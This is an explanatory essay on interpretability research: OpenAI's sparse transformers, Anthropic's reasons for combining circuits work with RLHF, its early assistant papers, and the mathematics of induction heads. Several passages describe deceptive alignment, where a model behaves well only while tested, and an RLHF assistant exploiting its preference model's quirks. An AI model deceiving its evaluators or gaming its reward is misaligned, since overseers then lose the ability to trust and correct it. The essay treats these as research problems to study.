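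Another circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0 and the threshold is 0.15. A simple list of ten tokens has one opening bracket and an average of 0.1, so the model closes it with one bracket. A nested list of ten tokens has two opening brackets and an average of 0.2, so the model closes it with two. But if the nested list is 40 tokens long, the average falls to 0.05 and the model is likely to close it with only one bracket by mistake.

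Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, and the full model made it on long lists. They could also cause the opposite error by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a simple list. These tests are the best evidence in the paper because the researchers derived the failures from the mechanism before looking for them. Dense models of similar ability also made errors on long lists, so the weakness is not unique to sparse training.

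The researchers chose these three circuits because they looked simple, but the explanations are not equally complete. The components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Someone might be able to find such a circuit without knowing the task in advance. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and components that the explanation leaves out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think this circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task. They describe the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable contains a set or a piece of text, as only partly interpretable. Some neurons in the more complex circuits still have several functions, though this is much less common than in dense models.

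A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Some of this is due to inefficient methods that could improve, but the researchers don't expect sparse models ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both its predictions and its interpretability. However, the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights.

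OpenAI therefore can't simply replace its commercial models with sparse ones. One alternative is to train a sparse model as a companion to an existing dense model. Gao and colleagues added a "bridge" at each layer to translate activations between the two models. They then changed the sparse model's activation for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to predict a single mark after text that had opened with a double one. A similar experiment with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. Both experiments used four-layer models, and the researchers call the results preliminary. They suggest training a companion on only one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, because explaining everything a large model does would take too many resources.

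In its announcement, OpenAI called the project "a very ambitious bet" and said mechanistic interpretability had so far been less immediately useful than reading the reasoning some models write out before answering. It also considered this reasoning fragile to depend on, because it might become less informative over time.

The methods don't divide neatly between OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had already changed a transformer's design to make its neurons easier to interpret, in a project called SoLU. In a 2024 update, its researchers said they believed this had been the wrong approach, but Anthropic also announced a small working group to look for other designs that would make interpretability easier.

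OpenAI released the weights and code of its sparse models, so other researchers can check its claims. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights. An explanation of a weight within one circuit may be incomplete, because the same weight can do something else in another circuit, on different text. Even so, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model could be explained individually. This was not true of the dense models in the comparison, which included Pythia-70m, a small language model trained in the ordinary way. The result supports OpenAI's claim that sparse training makes a network easier to interpret, but the networks that most need explaining are still dense.

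## Why did Anthropic pursue interpretability alongside training from human feedback?

Anthropic presented interpretability and human feedback together from the start. When it announced its first $124 million in funding on 28 May 2021, Anthropic (2021) said it would develop large AI systems that were "steerable, interpretable, and robust". It planned to make large models more reliable, build tools for interpreting them, and integrate human feedback more closely into their development and use.

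In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah said that "making a big bet on interpretability" was unusual for an AI company. He thought it was just as unusual to combine interpretability, human feedback, research on AI's effects on society, and scaling in a single team. By scaling he meant both training larger models and predicting how their abilities grow.

The reasons for a single team were partly practical, since interpretability researchers needed special tools and help from people who had trained large models. Olah also wanted to apply scaling laws to safety. A scaling law is a regular relation between, for example, a model's size and its average prediction error, which falls along a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. Particular abilities can appear much more suddenly, as when a larger model can do arithmetic that a smaller one can't. Olah suspected that a circuit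 changes at such a point, and interpretability researchers could look for the change. He also wanted to know how a model's size and the amount of human feedback affect whether it learns what people meant or only how to score well. If these effects followed predictable curves, researchers could say something about the safety of models not yet built.

### The case for training large models

All of this assumed that Anthropic would train large models itself. Olah argued that an organization that wants to make large models safe should do so. He said people will keep building larger models unless something dramatic happens. Large models differ in kind from small ones, so the most valuable safety research has to use them, and researchers who depend on other people's models work with ones that are one to three years old.

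The claim that larger models were coming rested on a strong trend. Danny Hernandez, a colleague of Olah's, had found that the computation used for the largest models was doubling about every three and a half months. Olah thought that one more company would affect the trend only slightly, but he accepted that every new participant reinforces it.

Olah argued that large models differ in kind from small ones. He pointed out that some of the largest language models answer a question wrongly but get it right when it is worded differently. Small models can't reveal this problem because they struggle to say anything coherent. Anthropic later found another example. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported that, on questions without worked examples, RLHF lowered the average score of small models but raised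 the scores of models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. Someone who had tried RLHF only on small models would have concluded that it makes models less capable.

That result supports using large models for research on human feedback. The case is weaker for interpretability, at least as Anthropic practised it in 2021, because its first circuits paper examined transformers with at most two layers. Olah recommended interpretability to researchers with small budgets, because many people can study a model that someone else has trained. Amodei also wrote in 2025 that many parts of the field don't need huge computing resources. Large models would be essential to interpretability if they contained important mechanisms that small ones lack, which the sudden jumps in arithmetic made plausible but didn't prove.

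Olah estimated the delay at one to three years. He expected academic laboratories to be furthest behind, because many had only a couple of graphics processors and no experience training even moderately large models. He thought a safety team at a company that trains large models might be about a year behind, or perhaps only six months, if it wasn't closely involved in the training. The team would have to build its own tools, find people who knew how to use the model and wait for a project that was still changing.

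OpenAI was such a company, and Olah had done the CLIP study there, which was his example of research that needed close access to an advanced model. The argument about delay therefore supports doing safety research inside a company that trains large models, but it doesn't show that the company had to be new. By Olah's figures, a new company would save at most about a year compared with a loosely connected team at an existing one.

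### Would another company speed up the race?

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Olah, raised the concern that a safety company building very large models might cause dangerous ones to arrive sooner. Olah had "a lot of sympathy" with this. He didn't consider progress in AI harmful in itself, but he worried about races that encourage companies to cut corners on safety.

Olah's main reply was that safety research can't succeed if it is always catching up, and that what Anthropic would learn outweighed any acceleration. As a rough illustration, he supposed that another laboratory spends 5 per cent of its effort on safety and Anthropic spends 50 per cent, and that Anthropic's safety research is 20 times as effective because it uses the largest models. For the same total effort, Anthropic would then achieve 200 times as much on safety, because its share is ten times as large and its research 20 times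 as effective. Olah said that his belief in this extra effectiveness was the most important factor for him. But the figure of 20 was only an assumption, and it would be much too high if the other laboratory also did its safety research on large models.

Olah also considered the possibility that large models are too dangerous to build. In that case the world would need a dramatic slowdown, perhaps a moratorium on models above a certain size. He thought governments and companies would agree to one only if they saw compelling evidence, and he saw no way to get it without working on large models. But that evidence might come only from models that are already close to dangerous.

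Olah's last reply was that people are already suffering from poverty and neglected diseases, and animals from factory farming. If AI is powerful enough to be a catastrophic risk, a safe version could probably do a lot about these problems, and he thought that missing the opportunity could be an equally great failure. This is a good reason to want safe AI, but it is a reason to accept faster development only if the benefits of getting it sooner outweigh the added risk.

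Olah added that a company's influence on a race depends heavily on its conduct, including whether its models are slightly smaller or slightly larger than the biggest ones elsewhere. A flashy demonstration may also do more than a dry technical result to persuade other organizations to invest. Anthropic's treatment of its first assistant is a partial test of its own conduct, and it showed the kind of restraint Olah had described for only about a year. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun to release Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

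In *Anthropic*, a page of his public notes, Andy Matuschak criticized the company for not discussing incentives in its 2023 statement. He wrote that founders, funders and employees all have strong reasons to accelerate, so a claim that they won't needs an extended justification. He also found no discussion of how other laboratories would react to Anthropic. His criticism applies equally to Olah's calculation, which depends on the company keeping its large share of safety research as it grows.

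### Good behaviour and its causes

Olah justified pursuing both programmes by distinguishing what a model does from why it does it. A model can behave correctly "for the wrong reasons", he said. The algorithm behind its good answers might be aimed at getting reward from people rather than helping them, or it might rely on a bias that nobody had noticed. Much of his motivation for interpretability came from problems that nobody had thought to test for.

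RLHF changes a model's behaviour without examining what causes it. Interpretability might reveal the causes, but researchers would still need something like RLHF to change the behaviour. For example, if they found that a helpful answer came from a computation that flatters the user, they would know to change the training.

Anthropic later began to call methods that make models behave better, such as RLHF, "alignment capabilities". It calls research into whether those methods have really worked, including interpretability, "alignment science". It compares the two to a security exercise in which a blue team builds defences and a red team looks for holes in them.

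A model that passes every test might be safe, or it might be "deceptively aligned", which means that it behaves well only because it is being tested. Researchers can make the tests harder, for example with a "honeypot", a situation designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, but a sufficiently capable deceiver would pass these too. Anthropic considered it nearly impossible to tell the two cases apart by other methods, and "merely very difficult" with interpretability. Other researchers dispute this claim about what interpretability might one day do.

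Olah didn't make the whole case depend on complete success. He described a series of hopes, each less ambitious than the one before:

- **Complete understanding:** Researchers know everything that goes on in a very powerful AI system and can be confident that it isn't lying or manipulating anyone. In the most hopeful version, people also learn from what the model knows about the world, an idea known as "microscope AI".
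- **Understanding one slice:** Researchers can't explain the whole model, but they understand its social reasoning well enough to tell whether it is being manipulative at a given moment.
- **Catching some problems:** Researchers find faults with some probability and don't claim to find every fault of any kind. When they find one, the developers get a second chance.
- **Measuring how common problems are:** Researchers can't vouch for the final system, but the faults they found in earlier models tell society roughly how risky it is.

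Even an unreliable check has some value if developers can act on its results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 models have a hidden fault, and that a check detects 30 per cent of the faulty models and never flags a sound one. It would catch six faulty models and miss 14, so about 15 per cent of the 94 models that passed would be faulty, compared with 20 per cent of the original 100. But if developers kept retraining a model until it passed, they might remove the fault or only change it into one that the check misses.

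### Building the first assistants

Anthropic's first paper on assistants appeared in the same month as its first paper on circuits. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) defined an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. They chose these words because they are simple and memorable, and admitted that the goals can conflict, as when a user asks for help with something harmful. They argued that language models had become capable enough for researchers to work on a general assistant directly. Success would provide a baseline for studying more advanced systems, while repeated failure would show which problems were hardest and support more caution about building larger models.

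The researchers trained seven transformers, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before. They started with methods simpler than reinforcement learning to see how far those would go. Two researchers wrote a 4,600-word prompt of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. A language model given this prompt before a user's question tends to continue in the same manner. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour, and the larger ones did better on the researchers' harmlessness tests.

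A long prompt has to be processed every time and takes up space that the conversation could use. Askell and colleagues therefore developed "context distillation", which trains a model to behave without the prompt as the original model does with it. Training minimizes

loss = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ gives the original model's probabilities, and p_θ gives those of the model in training. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are identical.

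This differs from training the model on the prompt as if it were more text to imitate. The researchers explained the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model that has the list in its prompt predicts 64 next. Training a model on the list makes it assign such lists a higher probability, but it doesn't predict that any particular text will begin with 64.

Paid contractors made about 6,000 comparisons of the models. Their ratings rose steadily with model size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, but hardly changed between 13 billion and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues didn't believe that the two largest models were equally good. They suspected that the contractors, who had only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly, had missed the difference. If they were right, human feedback was already becoming less informative in 2021. But the larger model may have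 had little advantage on the contractors' questions.

The paper also tested whether comparisons are worth collecting, since a developer could instead train a model to imitate good answers. Models trained to rank answers did much better than models trained to imitate when quality came in degrees, as with summaries, and their advantage tended to grow with model size. There was little difference on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a program passes its tests. Helpfulness comes in degrees, so the result favoured the preference models that RLHF needs.

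Four months later, Bai and colleagues used RLHF itself, on the same series of models. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, talked to models with 52 billion parameters and chose between two replies at each turn. For helpfulness, they asked for assistance and chose the better reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which told the researchers what to train against. The researchers collected the comparisons in three stages:

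| Source of the replies | Comparisons for helpfulness | Comparisons for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained by context distillation | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Several replies (usually 16) filtered by an early preference model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | none |

The weekly updates matter because a preference model is most reliable on the kind of replies it learned from. As the assistant improves, its replies become less like the old ones, so people have to judge new examples. In tests, crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained this way to earlier versions. They also preferred its replies to those of professional writers about 57 per cent of the time. Bai and colleagues warned that this result may not hold for real tasks, and nobody in that comparison was trying to trick the model.

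Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A preference model trained only on helpfulness scored much worse than chance on harmlessness, and vice versa. Training on a mixture of both kinds of data worked, and larger preference models were less sensitive to the proportions. Even so, when crowdworkers judged only helpfulness, they preferred an assistant trained only to be helpful.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the assistant learns to score well with one preference model instead of giving replies that people in general prefer, which was close to the question Olah had raised in the interview. They divided their data in half and trained a preference model on each half. Then they trained an assistant to get high scores from one of the models and had both score its replies. The scores agreed until the assistant had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the preference model used in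 training gave higher scores than the independent one, because the assistant had begun to exploit that model's peculiarities. Larger preference models were harder to exploit.

For much of the training, the gain in reward was also roughly proportional to the square root of the divergence from the starting model:

gain in reward ≈ constant × √D_KL

Doubling the gain therefore required the assistant to move about four times as far from where it started, by this measure. This relationship could help developers predict how much a model will change, but it describes only the model's output probabilities, not which computations changed.

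The human judgements were another weakness. Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on which reply was better only about 63 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. The crowdworkers did little fact-checking and often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. In one test, the preference models compared two answers to a question about American presidential elections. One answer admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The other was detailed and fluent but gave the wrong number of electors, and the preference models strongly preferred it. Anthropic's staff had written the wrong answer by hand, so it was unlike the replies the models had learned from, but the test showed that a preference model can reward an answer for seeming knowledgeable.

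Bai and colleagues worried that their methods aligned models only "on the surface". For instance, RLHF made the assistants speak more positively about all racial and religious groups, but their gender biases remained very similar to those of the starting models. Interpretability might one day help to explain such gaps. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept developing its training methods. *Constitutional AI*, a paper from December 2022, kept human feedback for helpfulness and used feedback from an AI model to train for harmlessness. Its experiments began with the same kind of pretrained models and the same RLHF process.

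### Shared staff, separate subjects

The two programmes' papers list nearly the same authors. All 22 people credited on the first assistant paper are among the 25 credited on the first circuits paper, and all 25 are among the 31 credited on the RLHF paper. But Anthropic credited its staff generously at the time. In *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, recorded after he had left the company, Neel Nanda described the circuits paper as an effort by everyone at Anthropic, and especially by Olah, Elhage and Olsson.

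The lists of main contributors overlap much less. None of the core researchers whom Elhage and colleagues name is among the six on the first assistant paper: Askell, Bai, Anna Chen, Dawn Drain, Deep Ganguli and Ben Mann. Jared Kaplan led the project behind the RLHF paper, and Bai ran most of its RLHF experiments. The circuits researchers had supporting roles. Elhage worked on pretraining and engineering, Olsson advised on collecting human feedback, Nanda contributed to discussions of research priorities, and Olah helped with research infrastructure.

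The two programmes mainly shared engineering. Henighan and Joseph were core infrastructure contributors to both December 2021 papers. Mann was a core infrastructure contributor to the circuits paper and a core researcher on the assistant paper. This overlap matches Olah's practical argument for a single team.

The two programmes studied different models. The assistants had up to 52 billion parameters and got their character from a prompt or RLHF, while the tiny transformers in the first circuits paper had learned only to predict text. When Anthropic announced a further $580 million in funding, it described its interpretability research as reverse-engineering small language models and beginning to understand pattern-matching in large ones. It listed "helpful and harmless" training separately. So in 2021 and 2022, nobody could use the circuits research to find out whether the new assistants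 behaved well for good reasons. The two programmes were meant to complement each other later, if interpretability could be extended to models of useful size. Anthropic didn't publish a large study of features in a commercial assistant until May 2024.

### How the company explained itself later

*Core Views*, published in March 2023, gave Anthropic's fullest explanation of why it wanted several kinds of research. Anthropic didn't know how difficult AI safety would be, so it described three scenarios and what it would do in each.

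In the optimistic scenario, methods such as RLHF and Constitutional AI are already largely sufficient, and research like interpretability would mainly serve to show that the resulting systems are safe. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible but enough scientific work can prevent it. If the problem was moderately easy, Anthropic expected to make progress by improving its training methods. If it was harder, mechanistic interpretability seemed the most promising approach. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and the company's job would be to prove this and warn the world. Anthropic noted that the worst cases might look like the optimistic scenario until very powerful systems exist, so it wanted methods that don't depend on behaviour alone.

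This is a sensible way to plan under uncertainty, but it is hard to refute. Anthropic had a use for interpretability in all three scenarios, so nothing it learned about how hard the problem was would count against pursuing it. Only a lack of progress would, and the company promised to change direction if other research looked more promising. By then it was also pursuing more than these two programmes. *Core Views* lists six areas of safety research, and Anthropic thought supervising AI with the help of AI might be the most promising way to train systems more capable than people.

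Anthropic also had to defend RLHF against people who doubted that it was safety research, since it makes products more valuable. The company replied that later safety methods, including Constitutional AI, couldn't have existed without it. It added that better-behaved models can help with safety research, and that other developers will invest more in safety if they see that it makes models more useful. Experiments by Bai and colleagues give some support to the last point, since large models lost little or no capability through RLHF.

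In his 2025 essay, the most direct account of the founding decision, Amodei writes that the founders chose to make interpretability "a central part of the new company's direction" and to focus it on language models. He compares the goal to medical imaging, where a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again to see whether it is working. Training methods such as RLHF would be the drug and interpretability the scan. Olah made a similar point in 2021 about right behaviour for the wrong reasons, so the founders probably didn't invent these separate roles for training and interpretability afterwards.

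The essay is less useful as evidence of how the founders reasoned at the time. Amodei wrote it four years later to persuade governments and competitors to support interpretability, and he says that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic inevitably affects his view of the history. The essay also presents the original decision alongside the field's successes since 2021, none of which was certain when the decision was made. Olah had been more tentative, telling 80,000 Hours that he had no confident view of what the safety problem was and that he had often been wrong about such things before.

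### Other possible motives

The simplest alternative explanation is that the founders continued the research they already knew. In its 2021 funding announcement, Anthropic listed the team's earlier work, including GPT-3, circuits, multimodal neurons, scaling laws and learning from human preferences, and the new company's plans combined the same subjects. Olah had worked on interpretability, on and off, for about seven years. He also said that he found the structures inside networks beautiful and wanted people to understand the world they would share with AI, motives that had little to do with risk. A company with Olah among its founders would probably have studied interpretability even if the safety argument had been weaker.

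Olah's expertise doesn't explain why he changed subjects, since his tools and results were for vision models and he could have continued with them. His move to language models, where he had to start with toy versions, makes more sense if he really believed that large language models were the main source of risk.

Anthropic also had a commercial argument for interpretability. Olah said in 2021 that AI models had become capable of useful work, but that their value was now limited because they were unreliable and nobody understood them. He expected the company to earn money by training large models and making them safe, though it planned to share its safety research. In 2025, Amodei said Anthropic would try to gain a "unique advantage" from interpretability, especially in industries where explanations are valuable. The law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, for example, which can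 prevent them from using an AI system that nobody can interpret.

This motive fits RLHF better than interpretability. Human feedback turned a text predictor into an assistant that people preferred, and Bai and colleagues pointed out that such models are easier to deploy. Interpretability had no comparable use in 2021. The early investors may also have put less pressure on the company than investors usually do. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who cares about AI safety, led the first funding round, and the other investors were individuals rather than venture capital firms. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, a legal form that allowed it to put its stated mission ahead of profit.

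Anthropic may also have pursued interpretability to help with recruitment, since an ambitious scientific project attracts researchers. Amodei's essay includes an invitation to join the interpretability team. But when Olah described the company's most urgent vacancies in 2021, he named two engineering roles and one in security. One was for an infrastructure engineer to look after a computing cluster that cost tens of millions of dollars a year, and he told listeners that making it 10 per cent more reliable would in effect give millions to safety research. Safety was clearly part of the company's appeal to applicants, but there is little evidence that Anthropic chose interpretability to attract them.

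Almost everything known about the founders' reasons comes from the founders or their company. Early press coverage adds little. Tech Brew, for example, reported the aim of "reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems" in the company's own words. The company's actions are stronger evidence. In its first year, with no product to sell, it let several of its few researchers spend much of their time on transformers too small for commercial use. A plan to make money quickly doesn't explain that choice, but both the safety argument and Olah's wish to continue his years of research do.

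## How can a small transformer be reverse-engineered?

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied small transformers with zero, one or two layers, where each layer consisted only of attention heads. They rewrote each model's output as a sum, with one term for every route information can take from an input token to the prediction. Many of these terms were simple rules about which token tends to follow which. In the two-layer models, they also found the induction head, a short algorithm for repeating earlier text.

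Other researchers had already derived the same kind of sum to study what transformers can express in principle. Elhage and colleagues, who didn't claim that the mathematics was new, used it to work out what particular trained models compute.

### Why the vision methods didn't carry over

Feature visualization changes an image in tiny steps. Researchers can't change tokens this way, because no word lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". They can adjust a token's embedding vector instead, but the result generally falls between the vectors of real tokens and doesn't correspond to any text.

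Attention was a bigger obstacle. In InceptionV1, each weight connects two fixed relative positions, so the weights of the curve circuit formed a visible arc. In a transformer, the text determines how far information travels. The same head may copy from the previous token in one sentence and from 300 tokens back in another, so there is no fixed weight between two positions to look at.

The residual stream also lacks anything like a neuron. A vision network sets negative activations to zero one neuron at a time, which encourages features to line up with single neurons. The stream only carries sums, so if someone rotated every vector in it and adjusted the matrices that read from and write to it, the model's output would stay the same. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected the stream's individual coordinates to have no special meaning. In March 2023, Anthropic reported that this expectation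 was wrong in practice and provisionally attributed the discrepancy to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales updates separately for each coordinate.

The researchers had made little progress in interpreting the neurons in MLP layers. They had learned much more about attention heads, so they trained models without MLP layers and studied the heads alone.

### The residual stream and its virtual weights

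In most of these models, the residual stream at each token position is a vector of 768 numbers. The model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and the equations represent a token as a list *t* of that length, with a 1 in the token's own place and zeros everywhere else. For a one-layer model, the whole calculation is:

x₀ = W_E t

x₁ = x₀ + the outputs of the 12 heads

scores for the next token = W_U x₁

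W_E is the embedding matrix, which has 768 rows and 50,000 columns. W_U is the unembedding, with 50,000 rows and 768 columns.

Since layers only add to the stream, a researcher can calculate how strongly any layer affects any later one. If the earlier layer writes through a matrix W_out and the later one reads through W_in, the product W_in W_out connects them directly, however many layers lie between. Elhage and colleagues call these products "virtual weights". They serve the same purpose as the weights between neighbouring neurons in the vision work. If the stream had four numbers, a head that wrote only to the first two would have no direct effect on a head that read only the last two, and the virtual weights between them would be zero.

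In a real transformer, an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to one, and they can affect the equally numerous neurons in later layers only through the stream. The researchers expected this bottleneck to be unusually hard to interpret directly, which is a reason to study the virtual weights instead.

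### Where a head attends and what it copies

Each layer in a typical model from the paper has 12 heads, and each head works with vectors of 64 numbers. A head has four matrices:

| Matrix | Rows × columns | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q | 64 × 768 | a query, from the stream at the current token |
| W_K | 64 × 768 | a key, from the stream at each token up to the current one |
| W_V | 64 × 768 | a value, from the stream at each of those tokens |
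| W_O | 768 × 64 | the head's output, in a form it can add to the stream |

The head first multiplies the current token's query by each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This gives one attention score per token. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The head averages the values according to these shares, multiplies the average by W_O and adds the result to the stream. If A(i, j) is the share of attention that token i gives to token j, then:

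output at i = Σⱼ A(i, j) W_O W_V xⱼ

A(i, j) = softmax over j of (xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ)

The four matrices appear only in two products, so Elhage and colleagues treat each product as a single matrix. They call W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. W_OV = W_O W_V is the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from a token and how it changes the stream.

Each product is a 768-by-768 matrix, but every vector that passes through it is reduced to 64 numbers along the way. Its rank, the number of independent directions it can transmit, is therefore at most 64. A head can copy from at most 64 of the stream's 768 independent directions and ignores the rest, so several heads can use the same stream without interfering much. Running a model with the multiplied-out matrices would be very inefficient, and their only advantage is that they are easier to interpret.

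Programmers usually describe an attention layer as joining the results of all 12 heads into one long vector and multiplying it by one large output matrix. Cutting that matrix into 12 blocks, multiplying each head's result by its own block, and adding the products gives exactly the same total. Each head can therefore be treated as a separate unit that adds its own result. McCormick (2025) thinks the new idea here is that the output matrix belongs with the values.

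The softmax is the only nonlinear step in this account of a head. To get around it, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model twice on the same text. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second reuses those patterns instead of calculating new ones. Each head is then linear in the second run. If a head gives 0.75 of its attention to one token and 0.25 to another, its output is exactly 0.75 W_OV x₁ + 0.25 W_OV x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the streams at the two tokens. The output can therefore be split into parts and added up again, but this doesn't explain why the head attended to those tokens, which depends on the QK circuit.

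### Zero layers: a table of word pairs

A transformer with no layers embeds a token t with W_E and immediately unembeds it with W_U. Its scores for the next token are W_U W_E t, so the whole model is one table with a score for each pair of current and next tokens. At best, it approximates bigram statistics, which are how often each token follows another in the training text.

The same product appears in every larger model, because part of the stream always passes from the embedding to the unembedding without any head changing it. Elhage and colleagues call this the direct path. In these models, the direct path no longer matches the bigram statistics exactly, since the heads also predict some of them, and it tends to cover what general rules of grammar don't.

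### One layer: skip-trigrams

Adding a layer of 12 heads gives the following scores at position i:

scores = W_U (W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(i, j) W_OVʰ W_E tⱼ)

Multiplying out the brackets separates the direct path from the heads:

scores = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(i, j) (W_U W_OVʰ W_E) tⱼ

This step, called the path expansion, splits the model into 13 terms, one for the direct path and one for each head. The matrix in the second pair of brackets is another table of tokens against tokens. It shows how much the head's attending to a source token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. The matrix W_Eᵀ W_QKʰ W_E is a similar table for attention, with a score for each pair of current and source tokens.

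Together, the two tables describe three-token patterns in which an earlier token and the current one jointly affect the next. Elhage and colleagues call these skip-trigrams, because any number of other tokens can come between the first two. One of their examples is "Israel", followed later by "K" and then "nes", as in the Knesset, Israel's parliament.

Most of the skip-trigrams they found copy a token. The software that splits text into tokens usually attaches a space to the start of a word, so " Ralph" with a space is a single token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph becomes "R" and "alph". Some heads partly specialize in copying words that are split differently in this way. At "R", these heads attend to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the score of "alph" as the next token.

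The researchers used eigenvalues to count the copying heads automatically. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales it. In the table that links source tokens to next tokens, a positive eigenvalue roughly means that a group of tokens raise one another's scores. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mostly copying, and reading the tables by hand gave the same impression.

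Positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies every token, though. In an invented vocabulary of two tokens, suppose attending to A raises A's score by 3 and lowers B's by 1.5, while attending to B raises A's score by 2.5 and lowers B's by 1. Both eigenvalues are positive (1.5 and 0.5), but attending to B makes B less likely. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat the measure as strong evidence of copying on average.

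### The errors that skip-trigrams force

In a one-layer transformer, the current token affects how much attention a head gives the source token, but the source alone determines which next tokens the head makes more likely. Because the head can't treat all three tokens of a skip-trigram together, it makes predictable mistakes. If one head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

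As an example with invented numbers, suppose a head puts half its attention on an earlier "keep" from both "in" and "at", and that full attention would add 4 to the scores of "mind" and "bay". The head then adds 2 to both words after either preposition, so it also raises the scores for "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". The direct path can lower the score of "bay" after "in", but it would do so even in texts without "keep". A separate head for each phrase would solve the problem, but the model has only 12 heads.

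Elhage and colleagues call these mistakes "bugs" and were pleased to find them, because these bugs would have been hard to explain from the model's output alone. They describe their examples as slightly cherry-picked, but say that such errors are very common in the tables. They didn't measure how much the errors worsen the model's overall performance.

The researchers claim to understand one-layer models only in the way a person understands a large database. A single table for one head has about 2.5 billion entries. An entry of zero may mean only that another head already does the same job. The attention table is harder to use because its scores can't be compared between different current tokens. The softmax also divides attention among all the tokens so far, so the same pair of tokens can receive a large share in one text and a small share in another.

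### Two layers and 169 paths

With the attention patterns fixed, a second layer of 12 heads multiplies the number of paths. Information can skip the first layer or pass through any of its 12 heads, and it then has the same 13 options in the second layer:

(1 + 12) × (1 + 12) = 169

| Route | Number of paths |
|---|---|
| Direct, through no head | 1 |
| Through one head in either layer | 24 |
| Through one head in each layer | 144 |

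A path through two heads works much like an additional head, and Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is the product W_OV² W_OV¹, where the superscripts are layer numbers. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, the path moves information forward two tokens.

No single virtual head seemed important in the two-layer model, but the small effects of all 144 could still add up. To test this, the researchers ran the model several times with its attention patterns fixed, measuring its prediction error each time. In the first run, they kept every head's output out of the stream, leaving only the direct path, and saved those outputs. In the next run, they added the saved outputs to the stream, which restored the paths through single heads but not the virtual heads. One more run of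 the same kind restored the virtual heads, which are paths through two heads. The change in error from run to run shows how much each group contributes. The virtual heads contributed little, and most of the improvement from single heads came from the second layer.

The researchers suspected that virtual heads matter more in larger models, because they provide many small, specialized ways to move information. A third layer of 12 heads, for example, would bring the number of paths to 2,197, and most of them would run through two or three heads.

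The count of 169 treats the attention patterns as fixed, so it leaves out another effect of depth. Second-layer heads calculate their queries and keys from a stream that already contains the first layer's output, so a first-layer head can change where a second-layer head attends. Elhage and colleagues call this Q-composition if it works through the queries and K-composition if it works through the keys. When a first-layer head's output passes through a second-layer head's values, as in a virtual head, they call it V-composition.

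### How an induction head works

In the two-layer model, induction heads formed through K-composition. An example is the text "Ada Quill met Ada", with each word as one token and a special marker at the start. The best guess for the next word is "Quill", because it followed "Ada" earlier.

In the first layer, one head attends mainly to the previous token and copies information about it into the stream at each position. The stream at "Quill" then holds information about both "Quill" itself and the token before it, "Ada".

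In the second layer, the induction head calculates a query from the current token, the last "Ada", and its keys from the marks. A mark gets a high score if it matches the current token. With invented scores, the result at the last "Ada" is:

| Token | Mark from the first layer | Attention score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | none | 3 | 4.7% |
| Ada | start marker | 0 | 0.2% |
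| Quill | Ada | 6 | 94.6% |
| met | Quill | 0 | 0.2% |
| Ada | met | 0 | 0.2% |

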